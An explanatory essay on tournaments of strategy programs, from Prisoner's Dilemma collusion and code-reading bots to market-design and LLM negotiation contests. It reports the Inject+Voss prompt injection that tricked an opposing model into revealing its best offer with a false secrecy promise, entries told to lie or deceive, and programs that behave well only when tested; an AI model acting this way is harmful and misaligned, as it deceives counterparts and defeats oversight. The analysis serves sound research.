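For 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs and added a league for single entries. Many more researchers had now seen that teams worked, and programs from different teams still took three of the top four places in the league without noise. Slany and Kienreich's lead program won that league with 20 helpers. Southampton won the noisy league by 5 percent.

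Ranking teams by their average score would have put the leader and helper in the worked example below every rival, since they average 5,120 points and each rival has 6,799. But in the noisy experiment the team of five would still have ranked first, because it averaged more than any rival.

Other researchers proposed knockout formats, expecting the helpers to be eliminated early and leave their leader without support. These formats worked moderately well without noise but could make the problem worse when noise was present. When Rogers and colleagues removed the program with the lowest cumulative score after each tournament, teams of three or more won every time, because the programs outside the team were eliminated first.

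A limit on entries also depends on knowing who submitted each program. Slany and Kienreich submitted two of their 2004 programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, with deliberate spelling mistakes in the email, and the organisers apparently did not notice. The way programs play does not reliably show who is colluding either. In the single-entry league of 2005, Slany and Kienreich noticed two weak programs that kept cooperating while the winner exploited them. They suspected collusion until they found that the two programs also let Slany and Kienreich's own, unconnected entry exploit them.

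Slany and Kienreich also prove that no general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether one will end up letting the other exploit it. This matters less in practice because tournament matches are finite, so an organiser can run any two programs and see what happens. It is harder to tell whether the programs' authors planned the exploitation.

### Was it cheating?

Bertram (2004), in *Iterated PD*, pointed out that the team had harmed even rival programs that would have cooperated. The first commenter, John Quiggin, put "won" in quotation marks. Slany and Kienreich respond to the charge of cheating by saying that the call for entries had explicitly allowed programs to work together.

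They are right about the rules, but inventing a student is harder to defend. The organisers applied their invitation unevenly. They admitted only one of the 11,110 copies of a helper that Slany and Kienreich had submitted, but let Southampton keep all 112 of its programs. Slany and Kienreich calculated that another 100 copies would have put their leader 43 percent ahead of Southampton's.

It was still an exploit in the sense that it defeated the contest's purpose. Axelrod wanted to know which strategy serves its user well among strangers. Southampton's winning leader played Tit for Tat against strangers, but its victory is not evidence that Tit for Tat does well among them. In Rogers and colleagues' noisy test field, Tit for Tat came sixth of 18 on its own, while a leader that used it came first with four helpers.

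### Programs that read each other

Southampton's programs needed several moves to find out whom they were playing. Programs that can read each other's source code can find this out before the first move, which makes cooperation possible even in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which people submit programs instead of moves, and each program receives the other's code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither person could gain by changing only their own program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the usual payoffs, two copies of CliqueBot get 3 points each. A person who switches to any other program faces defection and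 gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to switch.

CliqueBot cooperates only if the two programs' texts match exactly. If one programmer adds a space or renames a variable, both programs defect, even though they otherwise behave identically. Two strangers who both want to cooperate would have to agree on the text beforehand.

### Proving that the other will cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this problem with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The wording of the opponent's code no longer matters. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that will defect against it.

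It is less obvious what two FairBots do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so one might expect them to wait for each other forever, or give up and defect. In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that if a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies it in a few steps:

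1. Let *P* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself.
2. If a proof of *P* exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so *P* will be true.
3. This follows from FairBot's code alone, so the system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *P*. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

This version assumes that FairBot can search through proofs of any length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that the argument also works for programs that limit the length of the proofs they consider, if the limit is high enough. The two programs need not be identical, so strangers can write programs that cooperate without agreeing on the exact code.

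FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, earning 3 points when it could safely earn 5 by defecting. A successor, PrudentBot, also requires proof that the opponent would defect against Always Defect before it cooperates.

The move a program makes when it finds no proof matters a great deal. Duclaux and colleagues consider DupocBot, a version of FairBot with limited proof searches, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program's code produces the other's, so by symmetry the two must make opposite moves when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates. This result settled an open problem, and the argument has been checked with the proof assistant Lean.

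Duclaux and colleagues then worked out how eight programs would play each other and applied replicator dynamics. Every population they simulated ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. DupocBot was the only program that appeared in all of the fully cooperative equilibria. The result depends somewhat on which programs are included, since 97.5 percent of the populations reached full cooperation when there were ten programs.

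They derived these outcomes mathematically because the proof searches would take far too long to run, which also makes these programs impractical for a real tournament.

### The LessWrong tournament of 2013

In 2013 a member of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, organised a tournament in which programs could read each other's code. Each entrant wrote a function in Scheme, a programming language, that received the opponent's code and had ten seconds to cooperate or defect. Each program played one round against every other program. The organiser allowed one entry per person and told entrants not to copy each other's code, which ruled out teams like Southampton's and made a program like CliqueBot useless.

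Of the 21 entries, the three highest scorers all ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. The winner, with 39 points, was more likely to defect than cooperate. Each pair played only one round, so luck affected the scores a lot. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 points.

A participant later reran the tournament 100 times, and the original winner fell to third place. The new leader averaged 37.1 points. It cooperated with programs that always cooperated, and against all others it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that ran its code to predict its move could run out of time and get nothing, instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. The program in second place had defected against every opponent in the original tournament.

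Visible code therefore did little to increase cooperation here. Some entrants had written elaborate programs to outwit other elaborate programs, but many of the entries were very simple. This is evidence that useful code-reading programs are hard to write, especially in an unfamiliar language, and does not count against the theory.

A tournament on the same forum the next year had matches of 100 rounds and let programs simulate their opponents. Simulation offers a solution to the last-round problem that spoiled cooperation in Axelrod's first tournament. One participant described a program that checks in round 98 whether its opponent would defect in either of the last two rounds. If so, the program defects immediately and keeps defecting, so the opponent loses more than it could have gained.

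### Language models as authors and readers

Language models have made it much easier to write and read strategies. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave several models the code of 239 strategies from the Axelrod library and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a program that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time. It was right 84 percent of the time after a tool replaced every name in the code with a random string, so it must have followed the logic rather than just recognised a famous name. The task was fairly easy, however, because the opponent was always the same and never reacted. Newer models would probably do better.

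They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents rewrote their programs nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous version. They told some agents to maximise their score honestly, some to use deception where it helped, and some simply to maximise their score.

At first, many programs examined the opponent's code during the match. Later versions mostly stopped doing this and settled on variants of Tit for Tat, though the agents still read each other's code between matches to plan their next version. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate evolution, an honest population and a deceptive one were both stable.

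In a second game, players collected coins on a grid and could hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour. In this game, agents told only to maximise their score displaced the other two groups. The result therefore depends on the game, and all the agents used the same model.

*Code Driven Game Theoretic Evolution of LLM Agents as Holistic Strategy Generators* reports that models that kept improving their programs over many tournaments found cooperative strategies that beat the standard reciprocal ones. The models also wrote deceptive programs that first appeared harmless, then drew the opponent in and exploited it. An opponent that could read such a program in advance could refuse to cooperate with it.

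The Open-Strategy Dictator Game, mentioned earlier for its payoff matrix, replaces code with prose descriptions that a language model interprets. As first announced, the game had one player divide a fixed sum and scored each player by the logarithm of its share, so an equal split gave the highest total. Prose is easy for entrants to write, but it allows a new exploit, in which a description might contain text that manipulates the model into favouring its author, whatever the other description says. The organiser reviews entries by hand and rejects obvious attempts, but subtle ones may get through.

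### A password or a promise

A Southampton helper checked whether its opponent was on the team. Outsiders could not earn its cooperation by behaving well, and in Rogers and colleagues' noisy experiments the program that always cooperated came last. FairBot instead checks whether its opponent will cooperate, so anyone can get its cooperation by submitting a program that provably does so. Both players then get 3 points instead of 1. FairBot's method makes a conditional promise believable and benefits both players directly, whereas Southampton's needed a scoring rule under which the helpers' losses didn't count.

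Believable promises can harm people outside the agreement. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation as a model of collusion. Two shops could each run a program that keeps prices high if it can prove that the other's program will do the same, and their customers would pay more.

A password is also easier to fake, because a program that knew the leader's opening sequence could collect 5 points a round from every helper. Rogers and colleagues thought this unlikely because a rival met each helper only once and had little chance to learn the sequence. Slany and Kienreich guarded against it by having their leader and helpers repeat a short exchange of signals at changing intervals throughout the match.

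Visible code is harder to fake only if it shows what the program will do. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents, and found that more information generally led to more cooperation. They also proved that if both players can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move, the only stable outcomes in pure strategies are those of the original game. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection, unless something else, such as an enforceable contract or a mediator, changes the incentives. Testing a program on a few examples may not be enough to prevent this, because a program that can distinguish a test from a real match can cooperate in the test and defect in the match.

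## Entrants who write the market rules, 2007 to 2011

In the Trading Agent Competition's market-design game, held from 2007 to 2011, each entrant ran a market and wrote its rules. The organisers supplied the buyers and sellers, who could move to a different market every day. In the earlier trading contests, the organisers had written the rules and entrants had looked for ways to gain from them. The game is known as CAT, which is TAC backwards and short for catallactics, the science of economic exchange. The organisers' website, CAT Tournament, describes it as an abstraction of the competition between stock exchanges and the many "dark pool" markets that have grown up beside them.

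### One day in the game

Each market is a double auction, and a game lasts several hundred simulated days. Cai, Gerding and colleagues (2009), in *Overview of CAT*, describe what happens on each of them:

1. Every market announces its fees. The organisers' server gives each trader a private value for the goods and a number of units to buy or sell.
2. Each trader registers with one market. Some choose at random, while others usually return to the market where they have earned the most but occasionally try another.
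3. Over several rounds, traders make offers, and the market accepts or rejects each one. A trader can have only one offer open at a time, but can revise it free of charge.
4. The market matches buyers with sellers whenever it likes, at any price between their two offers.
5. Unmatched offers expire at the end of the day. The server then announces how much each market earned and how many traders it had.

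A market can charge traders for registering, for information about offers and trades, for placing an offer and for completing a trade. It can also take a percentage of a trader's profit, measured as the gap between the trader's offer and the final price.

In an example from Cai and colleagues, a market charges $2 per offer, $5 per trade and 10 percent of profit. A buyer bids $90, a seller asks $80, and the market sets the price at $86. The buyer pays $7.40 in fees and the seller $7.60. Both offered their true values, so the trade is worth $10 to them together, but the market takes $15. They would have done better not to trade, and if they learn from their profits, they will soon move to another market.

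### Three criteria that pull apart

A market's daily score was the average of three numbers between 0 and 1: its share of the profit made by all the markets, its share of the traders, and its transaction success rate. A market that accepted *B* bids and *A* asking prices and made *M* matches had a success rate of 2*M* ÷ (*B* + *A*).

A market could improve any of these at the expense of the others. High fees raise profits until traders leave, while a market with no fees attracts traders but earns nothing. A market that accepts only the few offers it is sure to match has a perfect success rate, but it has few trades to charge for and little to offer most traders.

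The success rate can also conflict with efficiency. In the earlier double-auction example, three buyers valued an item at 10, 8 and 5, and three sellers had costs of 3, 6 and 9. If they all offer their true values, the market's rules make a large difference:

| What the market does | Trades | Success rate | Traders' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every offer and makes the most valuable trades | 2 | 67% | 9 |
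| Accepts every offer and makes as many trades as possible | 3 | 100% | 5 |
| Rejects the bid of 5 and the asking price of 9 | 2 | 100% | 9 |

The last approach is clearly the best, but the market has to recognise the hopeless offers as they arrive.

The success rate mattered more than its equal weighting suggests. Markets divided a fixed total of profits and traders, but they could all have high success rates at once. In a field of eight, an average market with a 90 percent success rate would get more than three quarters of its score from that criterion.

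The organisers knew that the weights were a matter of judgement. *TAC Market Design*, a planning document by Gerding and Parsons (2006), calls any weighting "rather arbitrary" and mentions a proposal to withhold the weights until just before the game. Some people they consulted preferred to score profit alone.

### Secret scoring days

Gerding and Parsons also foresaw a version of the last-round problem from Axelrod's first tournament. Traders are slow to learn that a market has become expensive, so a market could attract them with low fees and then charge as much as possible in the final days. The organisers therefore chose the first and last scoring days at random and kept both secret until they had passed, so that a market that raised its fees too early would lose traders while the days still counted.

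This weakened the incentive without removing it, because everyone knew the total length of the game. The designers of the 2007 winner, IAMwildCAT, report that it charged nothing for the first 80 of 500 days, then raised its profit target during the last 100 days and especially the last 40 (Vytelingum, Vetsikas and colleagues, 2008, *IAMwildCAT*). The scoring formula limited the gain from this strategy, because a market could not earn more than the whole profit share for a day, however much it charged. When Niu and colleagues ran games in which every day counted, huge profits at the end added little to the final scores.

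### What the strong entries did in 2007

Ten teams entered in 2007. Each game took about eight hours and there were technical problems, so the organisers managed only two games in three days, and some markets missed part of the play. Niu and colleagues thought they could learn little from so little play, so they reran the contest ten times with 400 traders and the eight entries they could get to work.

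Traders' values and costs ranged from 50 to 150, so supply and demand balanced at a price of about 100. Buyers with values above 100 and sellers with costs below 100 could trade profitably at that price. A market needed these strong traders if it was to make many trades and charge for them. The others, the weak traders, mostly added unmatched offers.

Registration fees drove weak traders away, because such a fee is a pure loss to someone who rarely trades. Strong traders tolerated small flat fees but left markets that took a large part of their profits. PersianCat took 100 percent throughout, leaving traders only the margin they had built into their offers, and it quickly lost its strong traders.

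Mertacor lost them too, although it charged nothing at first. It raised its success rate by pairing strong traders with weak ones, as in the middle row of the table above, and the strong traders earned less as a result. It also discarded unmatched offers each time it cleared the market, but the server still treated those offers as open, so the traders who had made them could not revise or replace them.

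IAMwildCAT made the most valuable trades in the early rounds of each day and switched to making as many trades as possible later, when most strong traders had finished. Its success rate came close to 100 percent after day 150. It kept the strong traders, although its efficiency fell by 5 percent.

It set its fees by a similar compromise, aiming for half of an average market's profit share when it had too few traders and double the average when it had plenty. It collected much of this through registration fees, and about 90 percent of its traders were strong ones in the end. Most other entrants set their fees rather arbitrarily. MANX copied the fees of whichever market was doing best, which worked until the markets had attracted different kinds of traders.

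### Changing the field after the event

In *An Analysis of Entries in the First TAC Market Design Competition*, Niu, Cai and colleagues then ran the markets against each other in pairs, averaging ten games per pair. The table compares these results with those of the tournament, the reruns with all eight markets, and the next year's tournament. Havana and PhantAgent, fifth and seventh in 2007, are missing because Niu and colleagues could not run them.

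| Market | Place in 2007 | Score in the reruns | One-on-one wins, out of 7 | Place in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAMwildCAT | 1 | 240 | 6 | 6 |
| PSUCAT | 2 | 209 | 5 | 4 |
| CrocodileAgent | 3 | 180 | 1 | 8 |
| jackaroo | 4 | 183 | 6 | 3 |
| PersianCat | 6 | 129 | 5 | 1 |
| Mertacor | 8 | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| TacTex | 9 | 167 | 2 | Absent |
| MANX | 10 | 140 | 3 | 2 |

IAMwildCAT was still the best in the full field, but CrocodileAgent, which came third in the tournament, beat only Mertacor in one-on-one contests. IAMwildCAT lost only to PersianCat, by 0.620 to 0.614, a margin small enough to be luck. PersianCat's other results are harder to attribute to luck. A market that takes all of its traders' profits does badly when they have seven other markets to choose from, but much better when they have only one. PersianCat won the 2008 tournament, though Niu and colleagues could not tell how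 much its designers had changed it by then.

MetroCat, a simple market that the organisers had supplied as sample code, beat all eight entries one on one, including IAMwildCAT by 0.71 to 0.59. Niu and colleagues think that anyone who had submitted it unchanged would have won, much as Tit for Two Tats would have won Axelrod's first tournament. However, MetroCat had an advantage because its designers had tuned it for games similar to the 2007 contest.

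MetroCat's strength was its rule for accepting offers. It used recent offers and trades to estimate the chance that a new offer would find a match, and rejected the offer if that chance was below one half. To judge an asking price, it counted the sellers who had found a buyer at that price or higher and the buyers who had bid at least that much. It divided this count by the sum of the count and the number of sellers who had failed to sell at that price or lower. If the count was 12 and 4 sellers had failed, the estimate would be 75 percent, and MetroCat would accept the offer.

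This rule let MetroCat treat weak traders in the opposite way from IAMwildCAT. MetroCat charged no registration fee, so weak traders had no reason to leave, and it rejected their hopeless offers, so they did not lower its success rate. They still counted towards its share of traders, so MetroCat earned points for traders it hardly served, which comes close to exploiting the scoring rule.

### Later editions

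Four different teams won the five tournaments. Miller, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *An overview and evaluation of the cat market design competition*, played the winners against each other and found a clear and consistent improvement over the years. Some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with earlier entries, because many entrants published their programs and later teams could practise against them.

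In *How specialised are specialists?*, Robinson, McBurney and Yao (2010) found that the performance of 2008 and 2009 entries could also depend on the rival markets and the traders' bidding strategies. In *Mertacor 2009 Demystified*, Stavrogiannis and Mitkas (2010) ran seven markets, including their own entry, Mertacor, with four trader populations, each using a single bidding strategy. Mertacor came first with three of the populations and last with the fourth, whose traders calculated which offer would bring the highest expected profit.

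Their explanation is that Mertacor tried to trade at the price that would balance supply and demand across all the markets together, and estimated this price badly for the fourth population. When they made Mertacor use the balancing price for its own traders instead, it fell to fourth, second and sixth place with the populations where it had won. In every test, the top-scoring market was the one whose own balancing price was closest to the overall one. Success may partly cause this closeness, since a market with more traders is likely to better represent the whole population.

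Each of the organisers' traders used one of four published bidding strategies, and nobody submitted traders designed to exploit a market's rules. So we don't know how the winning markets would have performed with programs like Kaplan's, which waits for others to make offers.

### Whether popular markets are efficient

Seriously inefficient markets did lose traders to their competitors. In 2007, Mertacor's matching cost strong traders money, and they left. The three markets that kept the best mix of traders for most of the game all had efficiencies above 85 percent.

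Efficiency alone did not win customers. Vytelingum and colleagues ran games with six copies of the same market and measured efficiency across all the traders. Six PersianCats achieved 90.9 percent, six IAMwildCATs 90.6 percent and six CrocodileAgents 79.8 percent, while a mixture of markets achieved 88.7 percent. PersianCat was at least as efficient as the champion, but scored little more than half as much when competing with other markets. Fees explain much of the difference. They reduce efficiency only if they change who trades, and traders facing six identical markets cannot avoid them by switching.

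Splitting traders among several markets can prevent valuable trades. If the buyers willing to pay the most are in one market and the sellers willing to accept the least are in another, each market may match its own traders efficiently while the most valuable trades never happen. A trader learns from the profits it makes, so it has no way of noticing that it missed a better partner in another market.

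By 2010 the leading markets charged traders little. In *AstonCAT-Plus*, Chang, He and Luo tested an improved version of their 2010 entry against five other markets. The improved version and Mertacor, the 2010 winner, together attracted 57 percent of the traders. They also made the most profit, although they took only about 4 percent of traders' gains, compared with 20 percent for PersianCat. The ranking by total score matched the ranking by share of traders.

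AstonCAT-Plus had the highest efficiency and success rate of the six. In the game that Chang and colleagues examined in detail, its traders earned 19 percent more on average than Mertacor's. Mertacor still attracted more traders, even among programs that chose markets mainly by profit, and finished 1.7 percent ahead on total score. The difference in earnings doesn't prove that Mertacor's traders would have earned more by moving, because a market's average profit depends partly on which traders it attracts.

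A later computer search gives a more favourable picture of what competition selects for. In *A Grey-Box Approach to Automated Mechanism Design*, Niu, Cai and colleagues searched more than 1.2 million combinations of market rules, favouring components that had scored well in CAT games. The strongest combinations beat known opponents and had desirable economic properties when they ran alone. In the search against standard auctions, however, every candidate charged a fixed fee of 10 percent of traders' profits. Candidates therefore could not set their own fees, which the 2007 entrants had spent the most effort on, or attract traders with low fees and raise them later.

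## Negotiation tournaments, 2010 to 2026

In the market-design game, the market set the price once a buyer and a seller had made compatible offers. In a negotiation tournament, two entrants have to agree on the terms themselves and may get nothing if they fail. Researchers have held the main contest, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), since 2010. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports 7 participants in the first edition and more than 850 in total over 16 editions.

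### Offers, deadlines and fallbacks

ANAC's main league uses alternating offers. One agent makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. They take turns until one of them accepts or walks away, or time runs out. An accepted offer is final, unlike a promise in the board game Diplomacy. A deal can cover several issues, such as a salary and the number of days in the office. Each agent has a utility function, which gives every possible deal a score. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) explains that these preferences are private and stay fixed throughout a negotiation.

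Under these rules, an agent can do well by holding out even though this wrecks some good deals. Suppose a seller whose item costs 40 has time for one last offer, and knows only that the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 80. If the seller asks for a price *p*, its expected profit is

(*p* − 40) × (80 − *p*) ÷ 40

The first term is the profit from a sale, and the rest is the chance that the buyer accepts. The best price is 60, which earns 20 half the time, or 10 on average. Buyers would accept a price of 50 three quarters of the time, but it would earn only 7.5 on average. A selfish seller therefore loses half of its possible sales, although almost every buyer would have paid more than the item cost.

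A better fallback makes holding out more attractive. If the seller can make a profit of 10 elsewhere when the talks fail, its best price rises to 65, and the buyer accepts only 37.5 percent of the time. If the fallback is worth nothing and the buyer refuses to concede, the seller does better by conceding.

### How the scoring decided the 2025 league

In the 2025 league, a "centre" agent negotiated with several "edge" agents, one after another. In one scenario, the centre was a job hunter scored on the best deal it made. An early deal therefore became its fallback, so it could demand more in later talks.

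Every entrant played both roles, and its final score was the average of its two role scores. The last column below instead shows the average after dividing each score by the best of the three in that role.

| Agent | As centre | As edge | Official score | Score relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUFL | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 | 0.987 |
| SAC Agent | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 | 0.881 |
| UFunAtAgent | 0.686 | 0.078 | 0.382 | 0.932 |

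RUFL and SAC Agent shared first place. SAC Agent would have won on the centre role alone, but it ranks last of the three by the relative measure. The official average gives a lead of 0.02 the same weight in both roles, although that lead is small for a centre and large for an edge.

Results also depend on what a tournament measures. According to *ChargingBoul* (2025), which describes a 2022 entry, the league that year assessed both an agent's own utility and social welfare, the sum of the two agents' utilities. A deal worth 0.9 to an entrant and 0.3 to its opponent gives the entrant more utility than a deal worth 0.7 to each, but it produces less social welfare (1.2 rather than 1.4).

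As in the Santa Fe tournament, simple programs have done well. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) notes that most ANAC entrants, including winners, follow hand-written rules. In the competition's supply-chain league, where factories negotiate many contracts at once, the 2025 winners relied on rules of thumb for that market rather than elaborate models of their opponents. The organisers had kept the 2024 rules, and in one of the two tracks the 2024 champion still outscored the three new programs that shared first place.

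For 2026, Aydoğan and colleagues planned a league that would reward agents for deceiving their opponents as well as for the deals they made. The organisers also added a league for agents that negotiate with people. In an interim contest for that league, the leader scored 5,948 points out of a possible 10,000 and the runner-up scored 5,844, according to ANAC's *Tournament 19180 Results*. Each had only 24 negotiations, and the leader's average has a standard error of about 850 points, so their order could easily be due to luck.

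### The MIT competition

In February 2025, researchers at MIT ran a contest inspired by Axelrod's, in which entrants wrote a prompt for a language model rather than a program, as ANAC's entrants do. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that 278 people from more than 40 countries took part. Some were experienced negotiators, and others knew little about negotiation or computing.

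Participants practised in an online sandbox, where their agents haggled over a used lamp. They then entered a preliminary round about a used table, saw their results, and had another five days to practise before submitting a final prompt. The prompt had to work in any role, because participants didn't know what the final negotiations would be about.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Before each prompt, the organisers added a standard instruction for the model to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the advice that followed. This made it easier to attribute differences in performance to the prompts.

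The final round had three scenarios:

- **A used chair.** The seller could get $40 for it from a shop, and the buyer could get a similar one for $120, so any price in between was better for both.
- **A rental contract** between a landlord and a tenant.
- **An employment contract** between a recruiter and a job candidate.

The two contracts covered several issues that mattered more to one side than the other, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant might accept a higher rent in return for an earlier moving date. If the talks failed, each side got nothing in the chair negotiation and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the others.

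Each of the 197 finalists negotiated with every other finalist twice in each scenario, once in each role. That made 115,836 negotiations, or 180,098 including the preliminary round.

### What the four measures rewarded

The organisers judged agents on how much value they claimed for themselves, how much the two sides created together, how satisfied the other side was, and how few messages they needed. Language models supplied the satisfaction ratings. In a separate check on 228 negotiations involving people, such ratings correlated at 0.58 with the people's own.

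Agents reached a deal in 68 percent of the chair negotiations, 69 percent of the employment ones and 63 percent of the rental ones. The failed talks had a large effect on the scores because most of the measures depended heavily on whether the agents reached a deal.

Value creation is the clearest case, because an agent's average mostly reflected how often it reached a deal. An employment deal was worth about 4,290 points to the two sides together, with little variation between deals, while failing to agree left them with 1,000 points between them. Satisfaction also varied little among negotiations that ended in agreement. An entrant that accepted a worse price to avoid ending without a deal could lose on one measure and gain on the other three.

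### Warmth and dominance

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pursuing one's own interests. A prompt can score high on both. One author also scored a fifth of the prompts and largely agreed with GPT-4.5. The table shows their estimates as the difference associated with 50 extra points on each scale.

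| Outcome | Average | 50 points more warmth | 50 points more dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair, all negotiations | $28 | +$3 | +$3 |
| Chair, deals only | about $40 | no clear difference | +$4 |
| Employment, all negotiations | 1,634 points | +112 | no clear difference |
| Employment, deals only | about 2,100 points | −33 | +28 |
| Rental, all negotiations | 1,900 points | +226 | no clear difference |
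| Rental, deals only | about 2,700 points | −90 | no clear difference |

Warm agents earned more because they reached more deals. In the two contract negotiations, 50 extra points of warmth was associated with an estimated increase of about 10 percentage points in the deal rate. When there was a deal, warm agents got slightly worse terms than cold ones. Dominant agents got somewhat better terms in two of the three scenarios.

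Warmth and dominance together explain at most about 1 percent of the variation in individual results. But each result also depends on the opponent, and the differences look larger when compared with the gaps between entrants. In the rental negotiation, the 226-point difference is slightly more than the standard deviation of the entrants' averages.

These findings are associations, because nobody assigned warmth at random. People who wrote friendly prompts may also have written more careful ones. The cold prompts included an entry called Loser, which scored 0 on both scales and simply told the model to be the worst negotiator possible.

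The effect of tone is also hard to separate from that of price. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that agents routinely walked away from The Art of the Deal, an entry told to lie and manipulate to win. In a published example, however, this entry refused to sell a chair for less than $140 to a buyer who could get one from a shop for $120. A sensible buyer would have left even if the seller had been polite. Therapist 2.0, which scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, persuaded another buyer with the same $120 alternative to pay $126 for the chair and a small cushion.

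Vaccaro and colleagues compare warmth to niceness in Axelrod's tournaments, but the comparison is loose. Niceness worked there partly because players could retaliate later, whereas the MIT agents met as strangers each time. A warm agent could also still drive a hard bargain. Entrants seem to have drawn the opposite lesson about warmth from their early results, since the prompts of the 157 who entered both rounds became colder and more dominant on average.

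The advantage of warmth probably also depends on each side's alternatives to a deal. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, acknowledges in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating. Toughness can also work well when a rejection does little harm. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same multi-player game. The statistical agents earned the most, with aggressive proposals that others often rejected.

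### Attacking the other agent's instructions

A language model reads its opponent's messages as text, just as it reads its own instructions, and may obey commands hidden in them. Writing such commands is called prompt injection. An entry called Inject+Voss asked its opponent to list its next offers, ending with the best it would ever make, and falsely promised to keep the answer hidden. If the opponent complied, Inject+Voss accepted the last offer on the list.

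In one chair negotiation, this took a single message. The buyer revealed that it would pay up to $120, the price at the shop. Inject+Voss, the seller, sold at that price and got all $80 of the possible gains.

This was an exploit, since the contest was meant to test bargaining and the published instructions did not forbid it. The organisers let the entry stand. Taivo Pungas, who wrote it, works for a company that sells AI negotiation software. His *How I Negotiated My Way To Being 'Most Valuable'* reports that the agent won first place for most value claimed, but the research paper's supplement ranks it second on that measure.

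The other measures kept it from winning overall. Its satisfaction ratings were in the bottom 4 percent, probably because when the trick failed, it kept objecting to every offer and would accept one only after hearing it five times in a row. So the scoring penalised the exploit by accident. A version that used the same trick and then bargained pleasantly might have escaped the penalty. Opponents couldn't punish the exploit themselves, because they had no memory of earlier negotiations.

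The overall winner, NegoMate, came first for points earned, second for the other side's satisfaction and third for value created. Its prompt had the model write out a long analysis before bargaining, covering its goals, its limits and what the other side might want. Many newer models do this kind of chain-of-thought reasoning without being told to, so the same prompt might give less of an advantage today.

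### The same instructions with different models

The MIT contest used one model with many prompts, but researchers have also given different models the same instructions. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) reran an earlier set of bargaining games, NegotiationArena, with six models available in late 2025. In the main game, a seller with a cost of 40 bargained with a buyer who valued the item at 60. Each model played 120 games in each role, 20 against each of the six.

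Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, although it scores close to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks.

Ríos and colleagues take these differences as evidence against the idea that better reasoning leads models to the same rational strategy. The results don't establish this, because two models could both be rational and still settle on different prices. Bargaining games usually have many Nash equilibria. If a seller will take no less than 52 and a buyer will pay no more than 52, neither can gain by changing its own demand, and the same is true of any other price between 40 and 60.

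They have better evidence that sellers price crudely, since many still opened at 50 when their cost was varied between 20 and 40. The opening offer also predicted the final price closely, with a correlation of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro when each played itself. They attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first number mentioned, but sellers that open high and barely move would produce the same correlation. Changing who opens is a fairer test. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) did this with GPT and Gemini models and found lower average prices when the buyer opened, so a rule about who moves first can favour one side.

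Playing a model against itself can hide its weaknesses. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max with each other in supply-chain negotiations. When Gemini negotiated against itself, the buyer and seller did about equally well because both opened aggressively. Against the other two models, Gemini took 66.7 percent of the gains as a buyer and 47.9 percent as a seller. Qwen kept only 27.3 percent as a seller, but the published averages imply that it took about 60 percent as a buyer, more than GPT-5.2 did. A company that chose a model by its overall rank could therefore pick the wrong one for buying or selling.

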